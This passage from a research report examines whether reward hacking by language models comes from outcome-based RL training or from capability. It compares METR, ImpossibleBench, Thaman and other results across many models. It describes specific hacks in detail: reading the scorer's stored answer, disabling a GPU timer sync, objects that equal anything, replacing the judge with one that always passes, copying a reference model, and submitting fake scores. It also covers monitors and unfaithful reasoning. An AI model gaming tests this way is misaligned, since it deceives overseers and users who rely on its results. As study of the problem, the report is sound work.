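Forty-three times 0.7 per cent is about 30 per cent. OpenAI put the rate across all attempts at roughly 1 per cent, which is consistent with these figures if RE-Bench supplied only a small share of the runs.

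METR suggested several reasons for the gap between the two collections. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software. METR did not test these reasons separately. The first reason is a version of the access explanation, so the gap is weak evidence about training.

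Several of o3's hacks were technically demanding. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with an answer it had already calculated. o3's program searched the running scorer for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time. In another run, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything, a method that Zhong and colleagues later saw on impossible tasks. On a task built around programming contests, o3 replaced the function that judged solutions with one that always reported success, then submitted a minimal program.

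The first of these would probably have been beyond a much weaker model, as the capability explanation predicts. The task that o3 hacked every time had a much easier shortcut. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, written by a participant in a short AI safety course, describes the task, which is to make a training script run faster while producing nearly the same model as before. The script can copy a finished reference model instead of training one. As in OpenAI's training run, the most frequent hack was one of the simplest.

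### Whether o3 recognised its hacks

Older examples of reward hacking often involved systems with no general understanding of their task, such as an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and could not have known what its designers wanted. METR argued that o3 is different. After o3 had produced one of its hacking plans, METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. This suggests that o3 probably hadn't misunderstood the user in that case. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did match the user's intention. An answer given afterwards also doesn't show that the model had made the same judgement while writing the plan.

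METR then tried adding instructions to the fine-tuning task, with 20 runs for each wording. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate for that wording could plausibly be from about 48 to 85 per cent. METR thought o3 would probably recognise the scenario as contrived, so the result may not carry over to cases where the stakes are real.

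These results are evidence against the idea that o3 hacked only because it took its instructions literally, and they fit better with the idea that it learned the habit in training. METR also suggested that models may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

The replication gives this idea some support. Its author ran o3 ten times on the fine-tuning task, using a language model to judge the transcripts, and found hacking in all ten. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model and couldn't copy the reference made no difference. But when the prompt ended with a warning that cheating would mean disqualification, o3 hacked in only three of ten runs. The hacking returned when the author rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague.

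A drop from ten hacks to three is unlikely to be chance, although the author tried several wordings and had checked the judge on only a few examples. The disqualification warning may have worked because it meant a hack would no longer raise the score, whereas an instruction not to cheat leaves the score unchanged. A model that had learned in training to pursue high scores might respond this way, but so might one that was following the rules of a contest.

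METR paid its human testers more for better scores on the same tasks, but it knows of only one case in which a person used the kind of hack it saw from models. Skilled programmers can presumably find many of these hacks, so the ability to hack is not enough to make someone do it. However, the testers also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR caught this on rare occasions.

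### Searches for answers that did not exist

On the programming-contest task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to the contest problems, although the task did not provide any. METR was unsure whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. It counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something the model might have learned by hacking in training.

The capability explanation, that a model simply exploits whatever it finds, does not easily account for these searches, because there was no answer file to find. A habit that had earned rewards on other tasks would lead a model to search whether or not the search could succeed. At least one OpenAI model encountered such tasks in training. It found a leftover reference solution on one task and read expected values from the test file on another.

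A more innocent explanation is that o3 may have learned from pretraining to expect solutions, since public collections of programming-contest problems often include them. Only OpenAI could check which explanation is right, by looking at how often o3's training tasks had accessible answers and whether reading them had earned a reward. METR's count can't settle the question, because METR included these searches partly on the assumption that they came from training.

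METR made a similar but broader argument. It expects its tasks to be more like the environments where developers train models for high scores than those where they train models to follow instructions. A habit of hacking could therefore appear in METR's tests even if the model behaved well in conversation. This is plausible, but METR inferred it without seeing the training tasks.

### Missed hacks and comparisons with earlier models

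Some of the 43-fold gap between RE-Bench and HCAST may come from METR's closer search of RE-Bench. There, METR looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every o3 run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks. Reading the runs turned up many more cases, because many attempted hacks had failed and had not produced high scores. For HCAST, METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to flag suspicious runs and had people review them.

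METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an older model from October 2024. The search for high scores found three hacks and the automated reviewer found four, with two in common, so there were at least five. If the two methods missed hacks independently, the best estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2, or six. However, both methods could easily miss a subtle hack that didn't raise the score, and METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

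Reading a model's reasoning can help detect hacks. In OpenAI's training run, a monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of instances of the two widespread hacks, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60 per cent. Baker and colleagues could measure this because a simple text search identified both hacks. They had no such check for hacks specific to a single task.

Models' shortcuts also don't always appear in their reasoning. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with hints, including grading code that revealed an answer. When this code led the model to switch to that answer, its reasoning never included an acknowledgment that the code caused the switch.

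Comparisons between models are weaker still. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured overall rates across models. It saw similar behaviour from o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. While checking the detection methods, it had also found hacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which came before Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode.

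OpenAI's 2024 summaries of METR's work on o1-preview and o1 don't mention reward hacking, while its summary for o3 does. METR later reported that o1 had hacked too, so the omission may partly reflect what testers were looking for or chose to report. OpenAI also found no hacking by o1 on its security tasks, but that is similarly weak evidence that the model did not hack elsewhere.

Two later comparisons support parts of METR's account. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested o3 alongside models including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in scenarios adapted partly from METR's tasks, and found o3 the most prone to behaviour resembling reward hacking. METR also believed the problem was not confined to one model or developer, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026) reported exploits by every leading model it tested,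 across eight settings that included non-coding tasks. Grok 4, from xAI, had the highest rates.

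## Do the dates fit the training change or the rise in capability?

If rewards for passing tests caused models to hack, reports of hacking should begin soon after developers adopted those rewards. If capability was the cause, reports should begin once models reached a certain level of programming skill, however they were trained. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek released enough models between May 2024 and April 2025 for a rough check of both predictions.

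### Nine models in eleven months

The coding scores in this table come from the developers. Each is the share of tasks the model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing and similar tasks from public Python projects. The last column gives the first known public report, up to June 2025, of the model hacking a programming, research or security task.

| Model | Release | What the developer disclosed about outcome-checked reinforcement learning | Coding score | First report of hacking |
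|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Undisclosed | 33% | None known |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning; rewards undisclosed | 41% | September 2024, security task |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 October 2024 | Undisclosed | 49% | June 2025, RE-Bench |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | Some rewards from test cases on programming exercises | 42% | None known |
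| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Rule-based rewards, including test cases, as the main method | 49% | None known |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Reinforcement learning for long reasoning; reward hacking during training | 62% | February 2025, coding agent |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Undisclosed; OpenAI named fine-tuning and human feedback | 38% | None known |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Undisclosed | 55% | None known |
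| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Large-scale reinforcement learning, including tool use; rewards undisclosed | 69% | April 2025, HCAST and RE-Bench |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because developers ran their models with different supporting software. OpenAI also published two of the scores after it had released the models. It gave GPT-4o's score in August 2024, when it introduced the benchmark, and o1-preview's in December.

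The explanations are hard to separate with a simple count. Developers had disclosed reinforcement learning for reasoning or code in five of the nine models. By June 2025, there were reports of hacking for three of those five and one of the other four. Dividing the models by coding score gives the same result, with reports for three of the five models that scored 49 per cent or more and one of the four that scored less. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, also reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tried to cheat at chess. Counting that as a hack would raise both figures from three of five to four of five.

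R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are in both groups of five, so the four models that are in only one group are more informative. DeepSeek-V3 and o1-preview had disclosed reinforcement learning but lower scores, and only o1-preview had a report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and GPT-4.1 had higher scores but no disclosed training on outcomes, and only the Claude model had a report.

Because RLVR also raises coding scores, even a perfect match between scores and hacking would be compatible with the training-signal explanation.

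### When test-based rewards began

Researchers were rewarding language models for passing unit tests well before the first reasoning models. CodeRL, a method Salesforce researchers published in 2022, gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed every test, −0.3 if it failed any, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it did not compile. A program that passed by hard-coding the expected outputs would therefore have earned the full reward.

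The *Tulu 3* paper, which gave RLVR its name in November 2024, came two months after o1-preview. Its rewards covered mathematics and precise instructions, such as length limits, but not code. A month later, DeepSeek's technical report on V3 described rule-based rewards for problems with checkable answers. For exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice website, the reward came from running test cases. DeepSeek released V3 as an ordinary chat model, so a model without a reasoning mode may still have been trained with test-based rewards.

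Wu and Tang date the change to DeepSeek-R1. They experimented on models from late 2024 because they regarded these as the last generation before RLVR became standard. They reasoned that earlier reinforcement learning could have hidden or altered the hacking they wanted to study. Their date is reasonable for common practice, but DeepSeek-V3 also came out in late 2024 and was trained with some test-based rewards. The adoption date could be 2022 if it means the first use, September 2024 if it means the first large-scale use in a commercial model, or early 2025 if it means general practice.

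Developers can also train on test results without using reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In expert iteration, they sample many attempts, keep the successful ones and fine-tune the model to imitate them. If a kept attempt special-cased the tests, the model learns to imitate that too. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions* (24 October 2024), Barnes expected this method to easily improve models on tasks that have a clear score and can be restarted freely. Coding tasks with tests fit that description.

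A model can also pick up habits from another model's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on reasoning examples that an internal version of R1 had written. Khalifa and colleagues found that a small share of cheating examples in fine-tuning data was enough to make some models hack in later training. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether R1's examples included cheating, but fine-tuning on another model's output could pass on hacks even if the developer never rewarded the second model for passing a test.

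The kind of task may matter more than when the training was adopted, because a LeetCode exercise usually gives a model fewer ways to cheat than work inside a software project. Barnes guessed that o1 was not a very good agent, because it mostly tried to do everything in one step, and thought that training on tasks with many steps would help. By contrast, OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, and Baker and colleagues found hacks in a model that was learning to add features to existing projects. Anthropic saw special-casing mainly when Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked as a coding agent.

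This version of the training-signal explanation fits the dates better than the simple one because it would explain why reports of test hacking were rare in 2024, when RLVR already existed, and became common in early 2025. But it is easier to fit to the evidence after the fact, since no developer has published how much of its training used agents. Better agents are also more capable by any reasonable measure.

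Developers could date the behaviour much more precisely than outsiders can. Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for dangerous capabilities, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the final release. Giving each snapshot the same coding tasks with failing tests would show whether special-casing was already present in the earliest one or appeared later in training. To identify the cause, developers would still need to know what happened between the snapshots.

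### DeepSeek's models on METR's tasks

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with test-based rewards, but METR staff noticed no rule violations when they briefly reviewed some of its 30 runs on RE-Bench. METR ran the model five times on each of six tasks and published the results in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* on 12 February 2025.

A small review can rule out a high hack rate but not a low one. METR's figures for o3 imply that it hacked about 30 per cent of its RE-Bench runs. At that rate, even ten independent runs would have only about a 3 per cent chance of containing no hack. At a rate of 2 per cent, 30 runs would have about a 55 per cent chance. Assuming that reviewers would have recognised its hacks, V3 probably hacked these tasks less often than o3, but it could have hacked occasionally.

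V3 was also a poor agent. It sometimes tried the same failing action repeatedly, invented program output, or misread its scores through arithmetic errors. METR thought DeepSeek had probably not trained it to work as an agent. Although V3's coding score was close to o1-preview's, METR found it less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) on a wider set of multi-step tasks. A bug-fixing score can therefore overstate a model's ability to carry out a long hacking attempt.

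So V3 fits both explanations. It may have hacked little because test cases were only a small part of its training, or because it was not reliable enough to find and carry out a hack. Its low rate of hacking counts against the claim that any use of test-based rewards soon produces frequent hacking.

DeepSeek-R1 is more useful because DeepSeek built it from the same pretrained model as V3 but gave it much more reinforcement learning. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found R1 only marginally better than V3 on tests of dangerous capabilities. On general agent tasks, R1 did slightly better than o1-preview and roughly matched the leading models of September 2024. R1's training had changed much more than its ability as an agent, which is close to the comparison needed to separate the two explanations.

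### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI presented the model as the result of much larger pretraining and said that GPT-4.5 did not reason at length before answering. It listed the training methods as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and unspecified new techniques. There is no known report from GPT-4.5's first months of the model hacking tests, while Anthropic described special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that model's release system card.

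The two models came out in the same week, so a general increase in attention to hacking is unlikely to explain the difference, although Anthropic may have looked harder for hacking than OpenAI did. The training-signal explanation easily accounts for the difference, but so does the capability explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and GPT-4.5 solved 38 per cent. GPT-4.5 was strong for its date in general knowledge but not in programming, where it scored below DeepSeek-V3.

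The simplest hacks need very little programming skill. GPT-4.5 could certainly write a function that returns three expected values, yet it did not use the equally simple shortcut in Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles. Lack of skill is therefore a poor explanation for that result. It could still explain an absence of hacks on long coding tasks, where a model must first notice that the tests are weak.

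GPT-4.1 looks like a better test of the capability explanation. It solved 55 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, more than o1-preview or R1, without writing out long reasoning first. OpenAI released it two days before o3. METR's report on o3 described hacking, but there was no comparable report on GPT-4.1. If capability were enough to produce hacking, one might expect at least some reports of it in a model this good at programming.

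But OpenAI did not publish how it trained GPT-4.1, which it promoted for coding and agents. Rewards for passing tests would have been an obvious way to improve both, and V3 shows that a developer can use such rewards without building a reasoning model. There is also no sign that outside testers searched GPT-4.1's runs as thoroughly as METR searched o3's, though Zhong and colleagues partly filled this gap when they later gave GPT-4.1 their impossible tasks.

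### The hacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new)

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that hacking began with reasoning models. Anthropic did not market it as a reasoning model, and it had no extended reasoning mode, but METR found at least five hacks in its RE-Bench runs.

METR did not say how many runs it had searched, so the number of hacks does not give a rate. In its comparison with V3, METR ran most models at least four times on each of six tasks, or at least 24 times in all. Five hacks in 24 runs would be 21 per cent, close to o3's rate, and would suggest a strong tendency to hack. Five in 500 would be 1 per cent, which could be an occasional accident of sampling.

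One possible cause is reinforcement learning that Anthropic did not disclose. The company did apply some reinforcement learning to the model, since it has said it added a principle about disability rights, starting with this release, to Claude's constitution, the written principles that guide part of the training. It is unknown whether Anthropic also rewarded the model for passing tests.

The model's improvement at fixing bugs makes such training plausible. Anthropic reported that its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 33 per cent for the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months earlier, to 49 per cent. The American and British AI safety institutes tested both versions before release, and NIST (2024), the American standards agency, published the results. These give a more mixed picture:

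| Tasks | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software engineering tasks | 64% | 66% | 48% |
| Running tests on small libraries and fixing the bugs | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Building and testing a simple web service | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| Fixing simple faults on Linux machines | 86% | 76% | 60% |
| Fixing harder faults on Linux machines | 32% | 44% | 20% |

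The new model was barely better overall, but it improved a great deal on the tasks most like those used in unit-test training. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained it on similar tasks with test results as the reward. But fine-tuning on good examples of bug fixes could have produced the same pattern. The largest gain also comes from only two tasks with about ten attempts each, and with several groups of tasks, one could show a large gain by chance.

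The model may instead have found the hacks simply because it was capable enough. On 40 security challenges in the same evaluation, it succeeded in 26.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 25.8 per cent for o1-preview and 19 per cent for GPT-4o. So it was about as good as an early reasoning model at difficult technical work, despite having no reasoning mode. RE-Bench's visible scoring function would also have made a shortcut easier to notice.

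If this explanation is right, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have hacked RE-Bench nearly as often as the later version, because it was nearly as good on most of the software tasks. METR could check this because it has runs from both versions, which it used as comparisons for V3. If it searched the earlier version's runs with the same methods and found far fewer hacks, a change in training between the two versions would be the more likely cause.

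METR regards hacking on its tasks as evidence that a model learned to cheat in training. That may be right for o3, because OpenAI has separately described hacking during the training of a related model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), the argument would be circular if the hacks were the only evidence that the model had the training that supposedly caused them.

Undisclosed training on test results seems at least as likely an explanation as capability alone, given the jump in bug fixing, but the evidence is limited. The case shows that hacking did not begin with models that reason at length. The training signal could still be the cause, since a model can receive test-based rewards without learning to write long reasoning.

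### Claude Code and the rise of coding agents

Anthropic launched Claude Code, its command-line programming tool, on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tool lets a model edit a project's files and run its tests, so users who moved to it from a chat window could have seen more test tampering even if the model's tendencies had not changed.

The launch probably increased the number of complaints, but it can't explain the hacks that Anthropic found in training transcripts, because those came from before the release. Access to tools makes hacks possible but doesn't lead every model to use them. Testers had given similar tools to earlier models. In the government evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), agents had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. METR let V3 run commands on its general tasks and write and test programs on RE-Bench, where reviewers noticed no cheating.

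Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't have learned to special-case tests from the detailed reports about unit-test hacks that OpenAI and METR published in 2025, because its public internet training data ended in November 2024. That data could have included earlier descriptions of reward hacking, such as OpenAI's account of o1-preview and older research on games.

### Closer searches in the same months

METR's way of looking for hacks changed as quickly as the models did. In an October 2024 talk, Barnes gave an example of hacking as a reason to read transcripts carefully. A model that Barnes did not name had skipped the training that a task required and slightly altered an existing model's parameters to imitate the result.

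Neev Parikh of METR described what appears to be the same case in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded on 12 December 2024. The model had copied the finished reference model so that it spent no time on training. METR had not prompted it to cheat, and Parikh called the behaviour "completely unexpected". Parikh considered it cheating, but thought the model might not have understood that the task was to keep training.

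By February 2025, METR was briefly checking some RE-Bench runs for cheating when it evaluated V3. It mentioned that some models occasionally broke the rules, either using forbidden functions or storing results so that their code seemed faster. Neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor o3 was public yet, so METR had probably seen this in earlier models. For its June report, it searched o3's runs much more thoroughly. In a later evaluation of six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, METR used an automated monitor to screen 1,048 runs per model and gave cheating runs a score of zero.

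Because of this increase in searching, the reports don't follow the order in which the models were released. METR's account of hacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) appeared more than seven months after that model's release, and after the first reports on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Dating the behaviour by first reports would therefore place its start in the wrong model.

METR also changed what it counted. One RE-Bench task asks for a language model built without certain standard operations, such as division. In February, METR listed the use of forbidden functions as a form of rule-breaking. In June, it left this task out of its results on reward hacking, because models might have used the forbidden operations to raise their scores or might just have forgotten the instruction. A weaker model could easily appear to cheat on such a task just by forgetting the instruction.

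Still, increased attention is unlikely to explain all of the rise. The hack that surprised METR's staff in 2024 was apparently on the same fine-tuning task that o3 later hacked in every run. If earlier models had also hacked it in every run, METR would have seen implausibly good scores throughout its 2024 results, and Parikh would have had little reason to call one case unexpected. So on this task, at least, o3 probably hacked much more often than earlier models.

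The comparison is weaker for failed hacks, which METR found only by reading o3's runs. Earlier models could have made similar failed attempts without anyone noticing, particularly if they were worse at programming. Part of the apparent rise may therefore be because hacks succeed more often, which would be an effect of capability even if the inclination to hack came from training.

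## Many models on the same tasks, and the same model before and after RL

Developers and testers looked for hacking in different ways at different times, so their reports can't show which models hack most. A benchmark tests many models on the same tasks with the same tools, and counts hacks by the same rules. If hack rates still differ widely, closer attention or wider access can't be the main reason. Researchers have also compared models with the same pretraining but different amounts of subsequent reinforcement learning. Both kinds of comparison are evidence against the idea that capability alone produces hacking, but neither isolates the effect of rewarding hacks.

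### Eight models on impossible tasks

ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al.) uses 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected value with a wrong one, so a test that required `f(2)` to be 4 now requires 5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected value, so `f(2)` has to be both 4 and 5. A model can pass a one-off test with a single special case, but to pass conflicting tests it has to do something stranger, such as editing the tests or counting calls to the function.

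The team ran the altered SWE-bench tests against the developers' own fix and against the unchanged code, and discarded any task that either version passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so the team did not check its tasks this way. Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The team instructed them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

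On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 48 per cent and o3 39 per cent. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5's rate with one-off changes was 2.9 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues observed that more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 was the strongest model they tested, and GPT-4.1, one of the weaker ones, cheated very little. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated nearly twice as often as o3, even though it is a weaker programmer by the developers' own SWE-bench scores. The newer Claude models were more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cheated less, both in this study and in Anthropic's own tests.

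GPT-4.1 is the most useful of the eight models because there were no early reports of it hacking and nobody was known to have searched its runs closely. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, it produced only 13 passing attempts for the team to classify. If it made one attempt at each task in each of the two set-ups, that is 13 of 698, or about 2 per cent. o3 cheated on 49 per cent of the same tasks. o3 is the better programmer, by 14 points on SWE-bench Verified, but a gradual effect of programming skill would not easily produce a gap that large. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4.1, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the capability explanation than for the training-signal explanation.

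A model's ability seems to affect whether it can carry out a hack. Models cheated more often on tasks that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand the code even to cheat, and that this can take a long time on a hard task.

### How instructions and examples move the rate

Zhong and colleagues compared instruction wordings on the conflicting contest problems. The strictest wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent, but o3's fell only from more than 85 to 33 per cent. Instructions mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where going from looser to strict wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent.

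A trained habit explains this difference between small and large tasks more easily than literal obedience does. A model that was only following its instructions should have followed the strict ones in both places, whereas a habit learned on software projects would persist most strongly on tasks that resemble them. Most models also cheated more when they had an editor and a command line, and Zhong and colleagues guess that this may be because developers trained them with such tools. However, the strict wording may also be harder to apply in a large project, where it is less obvious that a test is wrong.

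Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person changed their ranking. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated about as often as GPT-5 without the option, but its rate changed much less, so it cheated far more often than GPT-5 when the option was available.

Examples from other agents can raise the rate just as sharply. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents contest problems from ImpossibleBench and forbade them to special-case or edit the tests. One of OpenAI's 2026 models, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. When Vaid added a sentence explaining that the system labels a submission "accepted" if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of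 68 in a group with an empty team record and no such sentence.

Vaid also showed agents a record of their teammates' submissions. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These increases occurred without further training.

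GPT-4.1's jump to 86 per cent means that its low rate on impossible tasks was not simply due to a lack of skill. It may not have come up with the cheat without seeing an example, a possibility Vaid considers. But agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it as accepted, and adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut gpt-5.6-luna's rate from 96 to 68 per cent. Whether the cheat appeared to be permitted clearly affected the agents' behaviour, as did their ability to carry it out.

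Copying an accepted cheat may not require RLVR. Vaid found the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and Tang chose a slightly newer Llama model because it predated routine RLVR.

A model's own notes can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, Claude models spent ten sessions repairing tests that really were out of date, and wrote themselves notes about it. A typical note recorded that when a test disagrees with the code, the test should change. The models then attempted 348 of ImpossibleBench's conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

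| Model | Cheating without notes | Change with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28–30% | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28–30% | +16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28–30% | +19 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | +45 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18% | +1 point |

The four Sonnet and Opus models differ in capability but cheated at almost the same rate without notes. With notes, the stronger ones cheated more. They may have been better at applying a rule they had written down, which is a different ability from discovering hacks. Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, cheated at nearly the same rate with and without notes.

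### Thirteen models on tasks with an honest solution

Thaman tested whether models hack when they could do the work honestly, which ImpossibleBench can't show. The tasks have both a proper solution and a shortcut, and they cover four kinds of work: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records. Each has six steps, which models attempt separately or in chains where later steps depend on earlier results.

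In one task, the model has to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. o3 instead found a leftover grading file that listed the answers, and copied them in two calls. In another task, the model has to train and evaluate a small prediction model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it checked only for three scores and a model file, and submitted plausible made-up scores with an empty file.

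Thaman's software flags such actions using a log of everything the model does. In a manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, Thaman found three false alarms and no missed hacks. Special-casing is only one of the six kinds of exploit counted, so the results are rates of reward hacking in general.

The table lists the models by task success. The harder versions of the tasks took about twice as many tool calls to solve honestly, but the available shortcuts were the same.

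| Model | Task success | Hack rate | Hack rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
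| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) had the same tools as o3 and faced the same detection rules, but they hacked less than a tenth as often. This is evidence that reports of hacking did not increase merely because testers started to look for it. METR also found five or more hacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), but in an unknown number of runs, so they don't show how often it hacks. Its rate on Thaman's tasks was 0.6 per cent, or 3.4 per cent on the harder ones, which looks more like an occasional lapse than a strong tendency, at least on those tasks.

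### Three models that decide the correlation

If capability drives hacking, models that complete more tasks should generally hack more. A rank correlation measures this by comparing each model's position in two lists, here task success and hack rate. A value of 1 means that the lists have the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders. The usual formula, for n models, is:

```
rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))
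```

For Thaman's 13 models, the squared differences add up to 341. The correlation is 1 − 2,046/2,184, or about 0.06, which is practically no relation.

Three models contribute 285.5 of that 341. R1-Zero ranks fourth from the bottom in task success but has the highest hack rate, a difference of nine places, which adds 81. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are among the most successful models and share the lowest hack rate, add 132.25 and 72.25 respectively. When the remaining ten models are ranked again without these three, the sum is 29.5 and the correlation is 1 − 177/990, or about 0.82. Removing only R1-Zero gives 0.18, and removing only the two Claude 4.5 models gives 0.59.

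The table can appear to show that capability and hacking are almost unrelated or closely linked, depending on whether three rows are included. There is no good reason to leave those rows out, but they are the ones where training seems most likely to have overridden any effect of capability. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, and the Claude 4.5 models came after Anthropic had reduced hacking in several earlier releases.

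Even the 0.82 is weak support for the capability explanation, because OpenAI's reasoning models are near the top of both lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have success rates from 76 to 82 per cent and hack rates from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent. Hack rates rise when the type of model changes. The reasoning model o3-mini completes about as many tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), at 82.6 against 82.0 per cent, but hacks about 12 times as often. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, at the top of the table, also have nearly the same success rate, but of the two only o3 hacked the standard tasks.

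Task success is a narrow measure of capability, and Thaman's models differ by only about 12 points on it. Still, if capability alone determined how often models hack, those with nearly equal success should not have such different hack rates. Opus 4.5 also shows that a highly capable model can hack rarely, whatever its training included.

Thaman argues that reinforcement learning raises hack rates and broader alignment training keeps them down. Thaman calls models such as o3 and R1-Zero "RL-reasoning" because reinforcement learning dominates their later training, and calls GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Claude 4.5 models "production-aligned" because reinforcement learning is only one part of their wider safety and helpfulness training. For each of four companies, Thaman compares a production-aligned model with one closer to the RL-reasoning type, and the production-aligned model hacks less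 in all four pairs.

These labels are partly circular. Anthropic has not published how much reinforcement learning the Claude 4.5 models received, and OpenAI also gave o3 safety training. Thaman places Claude 3.7 Sonnet between the two groups and treats its intermediate hack rate as consistent with that placement, but the labels are supposed to explain the hack rates. It is fairer to compare Anthropic's models by their known features. The hack rate rises from 0.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) to 3.9 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which adds an extended reasoning mode. That fits the training-signal explanation, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also more capable.

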